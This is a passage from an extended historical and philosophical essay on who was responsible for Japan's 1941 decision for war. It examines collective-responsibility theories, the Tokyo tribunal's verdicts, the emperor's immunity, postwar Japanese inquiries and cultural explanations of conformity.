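It is normal to want to be consistent with one's earlier decisions, even though this looks like Maruyama's submission to faits accomplis. A group can also give up an earlier judgment because it dislikes what follows from it. The emperor's instruction to start "from a blank sheet" let the Tōjō cabinet do this, so the earlier paper did not bind the men who chose war in November.

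### When doing nothing counts as consent

In the volunteer's dilemma, silence does harm only because the plan goes ahead unless somebody objects. It would do no harm if the plan needed every member's approval. The default is what happens when nobody acts, and a deadline sets when it takes effect.

Another hypothetical council of five can change its policy only by unanimous agreement. Three members want peace and two want war. If the existing policy is peace, the two cannot start a war. But if the council has already resolved to attack on a set date unless it decides otherwise, the three cannot stop the attack. The two cases differ only in the policy already in place.

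An extension is uncertain even when nobody is set on war. If each of the five is 90 percent likely to agree to one, and they decide independently, all five will agree only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

People also tend to put off acting until the last moment. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, roughly two thirds of them in the final moments. Waiting did no harm in the laboratory because a last-second decision still counted, but an army that has begun to mobilize needs much more notice.

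The Japanese leaders' paper of 6 September contained no such default. Their policy of 5 November came close, because it committed Japan to fight unless the talks succeeded. Even then, silence did not legally count as consent, since the war still needed approval at the conference of 1 December.

The November deadline mostly shifted the burden of argument onto ministers who wanted to keep negotiating, since they now had to reopen an agreed policy. But setting the deadline was itself a choice, because the leaders knew it would probably lead to war.

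The attack on Imphal is a purer example, although it had no deadline. It needed no further approval and continued each day until a general stopped it.

### Can a group be responsible when no member is?

Pettit thinks the discursive dilemma also shows that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. His case is strongest when every member opposes the result. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a raise to pay for a safety measure against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so if the company follows the majority on each one, it adopts a plan that all three workers think is wrong.

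Pettit argues that it would be unfair to hold any of the workers responsible, because each answered honestly and opposed the outcome. But the company did make the decision, for reasons it had endorsed. If only individuals can bear responsibility, nobody has to answer for any harm that follows, so Pettit concludes that the company itself must be held responsible.

Braham and van Hees call a harm without a responsible individual a responsibility void, and they deny that the workers' case contains one. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if he could act for himself, helped to cause it, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made his contribution less likely. Each worker had such an alternative, because he could have tried to stop the plan by voting no on a point he believed to be true. Pettit does not consider this alternative reasonable, because it requires the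 worker to misreport his opinion. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, also argues that members control the group's attitudes by acting strategically and are therefore responsible for what the group does.

The individualists seem to me right about a war council.

A minister who can see that his honest answer about oil will help to start a war is free to add that he opposes the war. This argument is weaker when people cannot tell what the others will do. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who forgot to say where they would meet and went to different places. Neither friend had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. Braham and van Hees concede that such failures of coordination can sometimes do serious harm.

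They also prove that, unless one person can force any outcome he likes, a procedure with at least three possible outcomes must allow either voids or what they call fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the result. Suppose a hiring committee splits evenly among Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chairman breaks the tie in favor of Ben, who works in the same field as Alice. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of field, but not for the choice of a man. The theorem shows that voids or fragmentation can occur under such a procedure, but not how often they do.

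Fragmented responsibility describes the decisions of 1941 better than a responsibility void does. Tōjō was responsible for refusing to withdraw troops from China, Oikawa for hiding the navy's opinion, and Kaya and Tōgō for consenting on 2 November. None of them was responsible for the entire war, so a historian looking for one man who was may wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible for any of it. Still, their responsibility was incomplete, because no Japanese body could hold them to account. Braham and van Hees's conditions for responsibility do not require such accountability.

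Pettit's solution is also hard to apply to Japan, because a group can answer for its decisions only if it holds reasonably consistent views and acts on them. Japan's leaders repeatedly put incompatible policies into one document, and the army and navy then followed different parts of it. Division within a government makes it harder to identify the responsible individuals, but it also makes the government less like a single agent that could be held responsible in their place.

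Thompson accepts that organizations can bear some responsibility, but objects to holding only the organization responsible. Its members would then all be equally to blame or all be excused, and individuals would still suffer many of the consequences. He also admits that blaming individuals has limits, because the harm may far exceed the sum of what they did. He therefore wants particular people to be responsible for finding and correcting faults in an organization's structure.

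Such faults are also the work of many people, as Thompson points out, and those who notice them often lack the power to fix them. Konoe, for example, saw the weakness of Japan's system in 1941 but could not fix it.

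## How blame was allocated after 1945

The Allied judges in Tokyo had to decide which individuals were guilty of wars that many offices had agreed to. Japanese politicians, officials and writers took up the same problem outside the court, some within weeks of the surrender. They called it *sensō sekinin*, or war responsibility, which covers legal, political and moral accountability. *The Geography of Injustice*, a history of war crimes trials in East Asia, notes that the term was vague and could mean responsibility for starting the war with China, starting the war with the Western powers, fighting on after defeat was certain, or losing.

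### One conspiracy from 1928 to 1945

The prosecutors brought 756 separate charges against the 25 remaining defendants for crimes against peace alone (planning, starting and waging aggressive war). The judges cut the indictment's 55 counts to ten in their majority judgment, the International Military Tribunal for the Far East's *United States et al. v. Araki et al* (1948). The first count charged all the defendants with conspiracy.

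The judges defined this conspiracy as an agreement between two or more people to wage aggressive war. Anyone who later adopted its purpose and helped carry it out also became a conspirator. This definition was convenient for the prosecutors, because most of the defendants had held high office for only a few years. Once they had proved the agreement, a man was guilty if he had known its aim and played some part, whether or not he had made any particular decision.

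The judges traced the agreement to the late 1920s, when a group of officers and civilians took up Ōkawa Shūmei's program of expansion by force. In their account, the group fought for years against politicians who preferred peaceful or more cautious expansion. The conspirators used propaganda, assassination and unauthorized military action until they controlled the government. The wars that followed were "not the work of one man" but of many leaders with a common plan.

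Maruyama saw the same quarrels and thought nobody had won them. The judges' account fits the conferences of 1941 poorly. For example, they convicted Admiral Shimada of joining a conspiracy that was more than ten years old, though they found he had no part in it before he became navy minister in October 1941, about seven weeks before Pearl Harbor. They never reached a verdict on Ōkawa, whose plan it was.

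The International Military Tribunal for the Far East convicted 23 of the 25 defendants of conspiracy, all except Matsui and Shigemitsu. William Webb, who presided, argued in his *Separate Opinion of the President* that international law contained no crime of conspiracy separate from the war itself, and that judges had no authority to invent one. Henri Bernard of France found the evidence insufficient. He wrote in his *Dissenting Judgment of the Member from France* (1948) that there was no direct proof that known individuals had formed a plot on a known date. In his view, the evidence showed only that influential Japanese had wanted to dominate East Asia, and that the defendants had shared this wish for some or all of the period.

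Bernard also considered planning a war more serious than conspiring to wage one. Cohen (2016), in *Dissent at Tokyo*, agrees, and criticizes the majority for using one grand conspiracy to avoid detailed findings about what each man had done. That is a serious fault if one wants to know who could have stopped the war, because convicting Shimada and Tōjō of the same conspiracy shows almost nothing about how they differed.

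### A duty to act or resign

The judges used another theory for the murder, torture and starvation of prisoners and civilians. Prosecutors had trouble connecting these crimes to men in Tokyo. Totani (2014), in *International Military Tribunals at Tokyo, 1946–1949*, explains that few investigators worked on atrocities because the Allies had given priority to crimes against peace, and that Japanese officials had destroyed much of the evidence. The prosecutors therefore had to rely mainly on circumstantial evidence. They charged the defendants both with ordering or permitting such crimes and with disregarding their legal duty to prevent them. The second charge did not require proof that anyone had given an order.

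Under the Hague Convention of 1907, prisoners are in the power of the government that holds them. The judges reasoned that a government consists of people, so particular people must carry out its duties. Their argument went as follows:

1. Those in charge must set up a system that protects prisoners and make sure it keeps working. They remain responsible even if they delegate the work.
2. If crimes occur anyway, an official is responsible if he knew about them and did not do what he could, or if he was at fault for not knowing.
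3. He cannot rely on a colleague's assurances when the reports are so frequent that he ought to doubt them.
4. A cabinet minister who knows of the crimes and cannot stop them can resign. If he stays, he accepts responsibility for what happens next, even if his own department has nothing to do with prisoners.

This makes it very hard for a minister to defend himself by saying that a matter was outside his jurisdiction. Tōjō mostly accepted the duties of his offices, but he tried this defense over the Bataan Death March in the Philippines in 1942. Many prisoners had died on the march, and he had taken no action against anyone. He explained that a commander in the field carried out his mission without specific orders from Tokyo. The judges called this a willful refusal to do the government's duty.

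The rule applied only to war crimes, but the judges reasoned similarly about Tōgō and the decision for war. He had told them it would have been cowardly to resign when the talks with Washington failed, but they pointed out that he did resign in September 1942, over a dispute about the occupied countries. Yoshida Shigeru, one of the first postwar foreign ministers, also thought Tōgō should have resigned when the talks failed, and refused to sign a petition on his behalf.

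### Two foreign ministers

The judges found both Hirota and Shigemitsu guilty of failing to prevent atrocities while foreign minister.

Reports of the killings in Nanjing reached Hirota soon after the army entered the city in December 1937. He raised them with the army ministry and accepted its promise to stop the killings, though new reports kept arriving for at least a month. The judges held that he should have insisted in the cabinet on immediate action, and they called his inaction criminal negligence.

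Shigemitsu took office in April 1943 and had to deal with protests about prisoners of war. In March 1944 the Swiss minister in Tokyo, who represented Allied interests, complained to him that he had sent 134 letters in about two years asking to visit camps and had received 24 replies, mostly refusals or decisions relayed from other offices. The judges thought Shigemitsu must have suspected the army of hiding something and should have pressed the matter, "if necessary to the point of resigning".

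| | Hirota | Shigemitsu |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Waging aggressive war | Guilty, against China | Guilty, against China, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and France |
| Failing to prevent atrocities | Guilty | Guilty |
| Sentence | Death | Seven years |

Neither Hirota nor Shigemitsu could give the army an order, but each could complain to the cabinet and, if that failed, resign. The judges accepted in mitigation for Shigemitsu that any Japanese would have needed great resolution to condemn the military, but they made no such allowance for Hirota. The conspiracy count probably explains much of the remaining difference in their sentences. Hirota's cabinet had adopted a policy of expansion in 1936, while Shigemitsu, as an ambassador, had repeatedly advised against the conspirators' policies. Still, according to Totani, all seven men who were hanged had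 also been convicted of war crimes, so Hirota might have lived if he had pressed harder over Nanjing.

Röling, the Dutch judge, would have acquitted both men. According to Klabbers in *Principled Pragmatist?*, Röling held an official responsible only if he had known about the crimes, had the power to intervene and had a duty to do so. Röling did not think every member of a government automatically met these conditions. Cohen points out that he would have acquitted only five defendants and thought nine deserved to die, though his admirers often treat him as an opponent of the whole trial. Radhabinod Pal of India would have acquitted everyone.

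Bernard demanded proof in each case that the accused could have prevented the harm. The majority had written that commanders can secure proper treatment by giving orders, and he replied that experience showed only that they "might". His standard protects people from punishment for things they could not have changed. But in a government as divided as Japan's, it would also excuse most ministers, since nobody can prove what the army would have done if Hirota had resigned. The majority asked whether a man had used the powers he had, which seems a fairer test for a cabinet minister.

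The judges did not apply this standard to everyone, however. According to Totani, the army's Military Affairs Bureau controlled the system for handling prisoners. Satō Kenryō, who headed it from 1942, knew of many foreign protests. The judges convicted a foreign minister who had passed protests on to the bureau, but acquitted Satō of war crimes because he could not act against Tōjō's decision. They made no finding on how his predecessor, Mutō, had treated prisoners while running the bureau, and instead convicted him for atrocities in Sumatra and the Philippines. They also acquitted Shimada and Oka of war crimes, although the navy had massacred prisoners.

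### Why the emperor was not charged

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, wanted the emperor's help in governing Japan. On 25 January 1946 he cabled Washington that he had found no clear evidence connecting Hirohito with the political decisions of the previous decade. He warned that an indictment would cause enormous unrest and that the occupation might need a million troops. In April the prosecutors left the emperor off their list of defendants. Cohen says that the American and British governments protected him so they could keep using him, and that the Australian, Chinese and Soviet judges objected, often vehemently.

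Webb, the Australian, raised the subject again when the trial ended. He wrote that Japan could not have gone to war without the emperor's authority, and that the emperor should have withheld it if he did not want war. Webb did not accept the risk of assassination as an excuse, because all rulers run that risk. He did not accept the ministers' advice as an excuse either, because the emperor had chosen to follow it. Webb added that the emperor had apparently always favored peace and had probably accepted the war against his better judgment.

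He was commenting on the sentences, not asking for a prosecution. He argued that a British court would take into account that "the leader in the crime" had received immunity, and he thought nobody should hang for aggressive war alone. His remarks caused an uproar and revived talk of abdication, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Judge's Query Rouses Storm In Tokio*, but the emperor stayed on the throne.

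Bernard went further, writing that the war in the Pacific had a "principal author who escaped all prosecution" and that the defendants could at most be his accomplices. He declined to reach a definite verdict on their part in starting the wars. Cohen also thinks Hirohito should have stood trial, but knows of no rule that lets accomplices go free because their leader has escaped. He adds that Bernard criticized the majority for neglecting individual guilt but made no individual findings himself.

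Cohen is right about the law, but the emperor's absence left a large gap in the court's account of how Japan was governed. He was the only man whom the army, the navy and the cabinet all had to obey. The judges could ask why a foreign minister had not resigned, but they never heard the emperor explain why he had agreed to war.

### The repentance of a hundred million

Japan's first postwar prime minister was Prince Higashikuni, whom Tōjō had proposed for the post in October 1941. In late August 1945 he called for *ichioku sō zange*, the repentance of all hundred million Japanese. *The Geography of Injustice* notes that this conveniently avoided any mention of individual responsibility. Like the resignations after the 1923 attack on the crown prince, it was a form of atonement that didn't require establishing what anyone had done. When foreign reporters asked Higashikuni whether the emperor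 was responsible for the war, he answered "absolutely not".

In August 1945, Ishiwara Kanji, who had helped plan the seizure of Manchuria, wrote in a newspaper that the people's "moral decay" was one of the main causes of defeat. But he later told crowds that false leaders had betrayed them and the emperor.

On 5 September 1945 the politician Ashida Hitoshi asked in the Diet why Japan had gone to war with more than forty countries when it lacked the means to fight them. He thought responsibility for the defeat could not rest on two or three leaders. Six days later, officials in the Foreign Ministry's Treaty Bureau wrote that Japan had lacked the clear layers of authority found in Nazi Germany. This was several months before Maruyama's first essay appeared. The view was also convenient for the ministry, because the Allies were about to start making arrests.

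The government planned to try some suspects itself, so that the Allies could not judge them alone. On 12 September Kido took the plan to the emperor, who objected that the suspects were loyal subjects and that he found it hard to punish men for fighting in his name. The ministers insisted, and he gave way. Historians have confirmed only one resulting case, that of General Honma Masaharu, who had commanded the army in the Philippines at the time of the Bataan Death March. His punishment was a cut in pay, but an American military commission later sentenced him to death, and a firing squad shot him in April 1946.

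Officials also drafted, but never issued, an imperial decree describing the war as a "tragic perversion" of the emperor's trust by a few militarists. Its account would have largely matched the Tokyo judgment's, with the emperor as one of the conspirators' victims.

### The War Investigation Council

Shidehara Kijūrō, who had warned Konoe in 1941 that moving into southern Indochina would mean war, became prime minister on 9 October 1945. At the end of the month his cabinet decided to investigate the causes of the defeat. The resulting War Investigation Council covered politics, the military, the economy, thought and culture. Politicians, journalists, philosophers, industrialists and former officers led its five sections.

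Shidehara kept changing his mind about the council's purpose. He told the Diet in December that a Japanese inquiry could discover where responsibility lay and lead to political or criminal judgments. But he had also argued that punishing the guilty would require a retroactive law, and that winners of future elections might use the precedent against the losers. An *Asahi* newspaper columnist replied in January that the government should pass such a law, since the people would never oppose it. By April Shidehara told the council that it was not a courtroom and that its aim was not to pursue war responsibility, though it should still find out where responsibility lay. He warned members to choose their words carefully because the Allies were watching.

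Baba Tsunego, the head of the *Yomiuri* newspaper, objected to the whole approach at the same meeting. He said that Japan had lost from the moment it began the war, so studying the defeat was beside the point, and that the mistake was going to war at all. He wanted the council to support a ban on war in the new constitution. Shidehara answered that the council's task was to give later generations an accurate picture of how Japan had come to be defeated.

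The council had little time to do this. In August 1946 the Soviet representative, Lieutenant General Kuzma Derevyanko, complained to the other Allies that the council included many military men and was collecting lessons for the next war. The Americans were uneasy too. The council closed on 30 September after completing only an initial set of investigations.

His suspicion was plausible, since officers studying why they had lost might well want to do better in another war. But closing the council ended the only official Japanese inquiry that could have questioned ministers, officers and civil servants while their memories were fresh and most of them were alive. It is doubtful that the council would have questioned them frankly. Ordinary soldiers had almost no part in the inquiry. Komatsu Shin'ichi, who had served in the Philippines and seen starvation and cannibalism there, had to record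 his explanations in a diary. He listed 21 reasons for the defeat, among them that the Japanese did not think plans through and had little empathy with other peoples.

### Deceivers and deceived

In August 1946 the film director Itami Mansaku published a short essay on who was responsible for the war. A group of film people had been naming colleagues they wanted to expel from the industry and had listed Itami among their supporters. He asked them to remove his name.

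Itami wrote that everybody said they had been deceived, but he had not met one person who admitted to deceiving anyone. Civilians said the military and the officials had deceived them. The military and the officials pointed to their superiors, who would no doubt point higher still. In the end only one or two people would be left, and they could not possibly have fooled a hundred million.

He concluded that the Japanese had deceived one another. The people who had made his daily life miserable were local shopkeepers, heads of neighborhood associations, minor officials and others he dealt with all the time, who enforced wartime rules with enthusiasm. He did not think being deceived was an excuse, because people who let others fool them so completely had given up thinking for themselves, which was itself wrong. He thought a nation that could cheerfully say it had been deceived would probably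 be deceived again.

Itami wanted each person to examine what he had done, so his argument differs from Higashikuni's call for general repentance, though the two may sound alike. Itami also gives an account of ordinary people as participants, which Maruyama's first essays lacked. His argument is much less useful for explaining the decision for war, because a bullying shopkeeper helped the government to keep fighting but had no say at the Liaison Conference.

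### The purge

In January 1946 the occupation authorities ordered the Japanese government to remove whole categories of people from public life, including career officers and the leaders of nationalist organizations. This method did not depend on anyone's confession. The authorities later extended the purge to business, local government and the press. It eventually covered more than 200,000 people, roughly four-fifths of them former military officers. It removed very few civil servants, because the occupation needed them to run the country.

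Purging people by the posts they had held was quick and avoided having to prove who had decided what. It also put an officer who had argued against the war on the same list as one who had worked for it.

The authorities began lifting the purge in 1950 as the Cold War intensified, and the remaining restrictions ended when Japan regained its independence in April 1952. Shigemitsu became foreign minister again in 1954. Kishi Nobusuke, who had signed the declaration of war as a member of Tōjō's cabinet, became prime minister in 1957. Kaya, the finance minister who had questioned the war on 1 November 1941 and agreed to it the next day, served part of a life sentence and became minister of justice in 1963.

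### Maruyama's two omissions

In March 1956 Maruyama published an essay on the blind spots in the debate about war responsibility. He compared Higashikuni's slogan to the ink a squid squirts when in danger. He was also dissatisfied with the left's habit of dividing the country into guilty rulers and innocent people. He wanted to ask how each class, profession and individual had contributed, by acting or failing to act, to Japan's course from 1931 to 1945.

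Maruyama argued that the debate had passed over two subjects, one of which was the emperor. In his view, it made no sense for a head of state with such powers to have no political responsibility, and the emperor could still accept that responsibility only by abdicating. Maruyama thought the emperor's staying on had set the first example of the moral decay that people complained about after the war.

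Maruyama also criticized the Japanese Communist Party. Some of its leaders had spent many years in prison rather than renounce their beliefs, which gave them great moral authority after 1945. Maruyama did not question their courage, but he judged them as politicians, by results. The party had claimed to lead the struggle against fascism and war, and it had lost. He argued that it should admit to the Japanese people that it had let fascism take over, admit to neighboring countries that it had failed to stop Japan from invading them, and publish a frank study of why.

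This standard is harsh on a small party that the police had crushed, and it extends responsibility to people who had no power to stop the war. It suits the emperor much better. It also improves on Maruyama's earlier essays because it doesn't depend on what anyone thought or felt. Under it, an emperor who believed he was only carrying on his ancestors' work would still have to answer for a war declared in his name.

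### A newspaper and a prime minister look back

The *Yomiuri*, Japan's largest newspaper, began its own inquiry in 2005 and published its conclusions in August 2006. Its editor-in-chief, Watanabe Tsuneo, had been an army private in 1945, and he wanted the Japanese to reach their own verdict rather than depend on the Allied one. The paper held Tōjō most responsible, followed by Konoe.

The newspaper's journalists divided the years from 1931 to 1945 into stages and named different people for each. They blamed Ishiwara for Manchuria, for example, and Matsuoka for the alliance with Germany. This approach fits the evidence better than the theory of a single conspiracy. It also let them include men the court could not convict, such as Konoe, who had killed himself before the trial, and staff officers the prosecutors had passed over. They were lenient toward the emperor. The newspaper could not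 compel anyone to testify, and nearly everyone it named was dead.

Prime Minister Ishiba took the opposite approach in the statement he issued on 10 October 2025, shortly before he left office. He observed that his predecessors' statements on the fiftieth, sixtieth and seventieth anniversaries of the war's end had said little about why Japan had been unable to avoid it. He examined institutions more than individuals:

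- Once the elder statesmen were gone, nobody could unite politics and military command.
- The Diet failed to restrain the military. In 1940 it expelled Saitō Takao, who had asked in a speech what the war in China was for, by 296 votes to 7. Two-thirds of the speech is still missing from the official record.
- Newspapers supported the seizure of Manchuria, partly because war news sold copies. Censorship later took away their chance to change course.
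- The government misread the world. In August 1939 the prime minister resigned after Germany surprised him by signing a pact with the Soviet Union.

Ishiba concluded that civilian control of the military requires politicians with the judgment and courage to exercise it. He agrees with Maruyama on the constitution and is more specific about the Diet and the press. But listing failed institutions can excuse the people who ran them, and it does little to identify who should have acted differently on a given day. Ishiba did not address the emperor's responsibility. He said he stood by earlier cabinets' positions on Japan's conduct abroad.

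### The view from the countries Japan invaded

The historian Duan Ruicong, quoted in *The Geography of Injustice*, thinks the biggest problem with the early Japanese inquiries was that they left out the people who had suffered from the war. The council, the Foreign Ministry and the services all studied why Japan had lost, but did not reflect on the invasion itself. Shidehara asked how to avoid repeating the mistake, a question that could apply to any failed policy.

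The Tokyo tribunal included judges from China, the Philippines and India, and it heard months of testimony about atrocities across Asia. But Korea and Taiwan, which Japan had ruled as colonies, had no judge. Even Judge Bernard, who was troubled by the trial, called the opening of the Pacific war the most serious crime against peace. Cohen remarks that Bernard never explained why fourteen years of war and occupation in China were less serious.

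From China's perspective, the question of who was responsible for the decision of December 1941 comes late in the story, because Japanese armies had already been fighting there for years under successive cabinets. It made little difference to the people in their path whether Tokyo had planned each advance or only accepted it afterward, and they had good reason to hold the Japanese state responsible for all of it.

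The Chinese government nevertheless found it useful to blame individuals. When it restored relations with Japan in 1972, it held a small group of militarists responsible and described the Japanese people as their victims too. In 1978 the priests of Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine to Japan's war dead, quietly added 14 of the Tokyo defendants to those honored there, including Tōjō, Hirota and Matsui. After Prime Minister Nakasone Yasuhiro paid an official visit in 1985, China protested that he had hurt the feelings of the war's victims in both countries.

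## Whether Japan was unusual

The War Investigation Council, the *Yomiuri* and Prime Minister Ishiba all looked for the causes of the war inside Japan. Studying only Japan can reveal faults in its government, but not whether other governments shared them. Maruyama compared Japan with the West, but his main example was the Nazi leadership, and the Nuremberg defendants were nearly as evasive as the Japanese defendants.

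Historians and social scientists have attributed the problem to Japanese culture, to the Meiji institutions, or to large organizations in general. If the cause was culture, Japanese people should avoid responsibility more than others do, whatever constitution they live under. If it was the Meiji institutions, other countries with similar rules should have had similar problems. If responsibility becomes unclear in every large organization, Japan was not unusual, and something else must explain why it went to war.

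### The collectivist Japanese

In the decades after 1945, Japanese readers bought large numbers of books about what made them Japanese, a genre called *Nihonjinron*. The psychologist Takano (2024), in *Japanese Collectivism*, cites a list of 698 such books published from 1946 to 1978. The bestsellers among them described the Japanese as collectivists, who put their group before themselves. Writers used this trait to explain school bullying, the postwar economic boom and the militarism of the 1930s.

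Maruyama doesn't quite belong among writers on Japanese uniqueness, because he blamed a state and an official doctrine that were both less than a century old. According to The Independent, Peter Dale quotes him in *The Myth of Japanese Uniqueness*, an attack on theories of that kind. But Maruyama also wrote sweepingly about how "the Japanese" think, and readers can easily take him to be describing a national character.

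In the 1980s the sociologists Sugimoto Yoshio and Ross Mouer checked the evidence in some of the best-known books on Japan. They found that in *Japanese Society*, Nakane Chie gave no evidence for 69 percent of the descriptive statements about Japan and did not specify the country of comparison for 88 percent. They argued that by choosing examples this freely, one could equally well prove that the Japanese are individualists, since sumo and judo are contests between individuals while the West's most popular sports are team games. Postwar Japan was also not especially harmonious. They reported 385 violent social disturbances there between 1952 and 1960, compared with 163 in France between 1950 and 1960.

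Systematic comparisons have mostly not found Japanese people to be more collectivistic than Americans. Takano and Osaka (1997), in *"Japanese collectivism" and "American individualism"*, reviewed ten studies of Japanese and Americans. Seven found no substantial difference, and three found the Japanese students more individualistic. Takano's 2024 review in *Psychological Studies* covered 48 comparisons and still found no overall difference. A large 2002 meta-analysis by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier found that white Americans were no less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans, though they were less collectivistic than Chinese.

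Many of these studies used questionnaires, which can hide differences between countries. A Japanese student rating his loyalty to his group probably compares himself with other Japanese, and an American with other Americans. If everyone in one country is very loyal, people there may still rate themselves as average. Experiments avoid this problem because they record what people do.

### Matching lines in seventeen countries

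In the 1950s the American psychologist Solomon Asch ran the standard experiment on conformity. He asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, which hardly anyone gets wrong alone. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. His participants went along with them on 37 percent of those trials.

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of this type, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. They compared the results with surveys of each country's values and found more conformity in collectivist countries. This is the best experimental evidence for a cultural explanation. In the best-known of these surveys, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, the United States scored 91 for individualism and Japan 46. Bond and Smith estimate that each point lowers conformity by 0.007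 standard deviations, so the 45-point gap would make the Japanese about 0.3 standard deviations more conformist than Americans.

Conformity had also declined since Asch's time, by about 0.009 standard deviations a year in the same analysis. At that rate, it would fall in 35 years by as much as the expected difference between Americans and Japanese. Culture may therefore affect conformity but change too quickly to explain how one country behaves for centuries. The model also left much of the variation between experiments unexplained.

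Only five of the 133 experiments took place in Japan, and Bond and Smith call the Japanese research inconclusive. In 1970, Robert Frager found less conformity than a comparable American study had, and some signs that students deliberately went against the group. His participants faced a majority of strangers, whereas Williams and Sogon used groups of friends in 1984 and got one of the four largest effects in the collection. Matsuda compared different relationships between the participant and the group and did not find the expected differences.

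Takano and Sogon returned to the question in 2008, testing whether Japanese people conform strongly within their own groups. Their subjects were 40 male students, each facing six to nine confederates. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) gives the error rate as 25 percent, while *Paper Review* (2024), a blog post about the experiment, gives 22.5 percent. Neither figure exceeds the 25 percent average for close copies of Asch's experiment. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result does not suggest that Japanese people are unusually submissive.

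Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's conformity experiment with 210 people in Bern, Switzerland. Participants followed the group to a wrong answer 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent when they earned money for being right. They also went along with the group on 38 percent of the political questions, which had no correct answer. These results suggest that much of what Yamamoto called kūki also exists outside Japan.

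None of these experiments reproduces a Liaison Conference. An admiral in 1941 had known many of his colleagues for decades and could lose his career or his life, while a student in an experiment risks only a moment's embarrassment. Bond and Smith add that what looks like conformity in one country may count as tact in another. The experiments make it unlikely that Japanese people in general were much more conformist than others, but they cannot show how the officers of one army behaved toward one another after years in the same schools and barracks.

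### "Made in Japan"

The cultural explanation returned after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kurokawa Kiyoshi, which reported in July 2012. In his introduction to the English edition, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "made in Japan". He blamed obedience, reluctance to question authority, and devotion to the group, and wrote that other Japanese in the same posts might well have produced the same result. The Japanese edition did not describe the accident in these terms.

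The body of the report gives a more ordinary explanation. The commission called the accident man-made and described collusion between the government, the nuclear regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In any country, a regulator in that position would face pressure to be lenient.

Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who had studied Japan for decades, wrote in the *Financial Times* to object to Kurokawa's introduction. He argued that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. He also pointed out that a commission of reflexively obedient Japanese could hardly have written such a scathing report on their own authorities.

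Curtis's first point shows that the cultural explanation is convenient for the people in charge, but not that it is false. Culture could influence a manager who still had a choice. In Asch's experiments, people resisted the group on most trials. But Kurokawa's claim about other Japanese in the same posts can be compared with what happened at the Onagawa plant, on the same coast. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicenter than Fukushima Daiichi and survived, largely because its owner had built it almost 15 meters above the sea, at the insistence of an executive named Hirai Yanosuke. The Fukushima reactors stood about 10 meters above the sea, and the tsunami flooded them.

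Japanese trade negotiators had used culture as an excuse before. The New York Review of Books described how they sometimes argued that too much foreign competition would threaten Japanese harmony.

### A state without a center

The best-known recent version of Maruyama's thesis is *The Enigma of Japanese Power* (1989), by the Dutch journalist Karel van Wolferen. He described Japan as a truncated pyramid, in which ministries, companies and politicians shared power and nobody stood at the top. FEE, an American free-market foundation, quotes his remark that in Japan "the buck keeps circulating".

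In the interview *Japan in the Age of Uncertainty*, van Wolferen recalls first noticing this when Prime Minister Ōhira Masayoshi visited President Carter during a trade dispute. The Americans expected the two leaders to work out a settlement, but van Wolferen realized that neither Ōhira nor anyone else in Tokyo could have carried out an agreement. Konoe had faced a similar difficulty when he hoped to meet Roosevelt in 1941.

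In *No Brakes, No Compass*, van Wolferen mostly blames politics rather than Japanese culture, though readers often take the argument for a cultural theory. He distinguishes administrative decisions, which adjust an existing policy, from political ones, which commit the country to something new. In his view, Japanese officials were very good at administrative decisions, but nobody since the Meiji oligarchs had had the authority to make political ones. He denies that Japan ran on consensus more than other countries did.

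The economist Leon Hollerman replied in *The Headquarters Nation*, an article in The National Interest, that the pyramid did have a top, occupied by a few powerful ministries and companies acting together. Van Wolferen answered that this group could pursue economic growth but disagreed about almost everything else. He cited Japan's confused response to the Gulf crisis of 1990, when the Foreign Ministry, the Finance Ministry and the opposition each defended its own position and no one could overrule them.

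If van Wolferen was right, Japan still lacked a political center after the emperor had lost his power and the independent general staffs and the Meiji Constitution were gone, so those institutions can't be the whole cause. But later events are evidence against a permanent national flaw. Electoral reform in 1994 and a government reorganization in 2001 strengthened the prime minister. When Prime Minister Koizumi Jun'ichirō wanted to dissolve the lower house in August 2005, his agriculture minister refused to sign, so Koizumi dismissed him and went ahead. The postwar constitution had always allowed prime ministers to dismiss ministers, a power Konoe had lacked.

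### The disobedient army

In *Curse on This Country* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach describes an army that was almost the opposite of Kurokawa's obedient nation. Japanese officers often defied their government, and he attributes this to how the Meiji leaders took and organized power.

During the 1860s, samurai activists disobeyed their own lords and killed officials in the emperor's name. The new regime honored them as patriots, which gave later rebels with sincere motives a respectable precedent. Its leaders governed on behalf of an emperor whose real wishes few people could know, so anyone who disliked a policy could claim to understand his will better than the government did. Orbach calls this a hazy center. The leaders also treated national expansion as good in itself and never settled where it should end.

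Japanese authorities often tolerated disobedience when it extended Japan's power. In 1874 Saigō Tsugumichi, who commanded an expedition to Taiwan, let ships sail after the government had told him to wait, and the government then accepted the expedition. In 1895 Miura Gorō, Japan's minister in Korea, organized the murder of Queen Min. A court in Hiroshima released him for lack of evidence. Officers who considered killing a Manchurian warlord in 1928 or seizing Manchuria in 1931 knew that men who had done such things before had gone unpunished.

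Orbach shows that the main decisions behind this pattern were often reasonable at the time. The independent general staff of 1878, for example, was partly an attempt to keep soldiers out of politics. His account improves on Maruyama's by explaining that the outlaw gained power over officials because they had repeatedly rewarded him.

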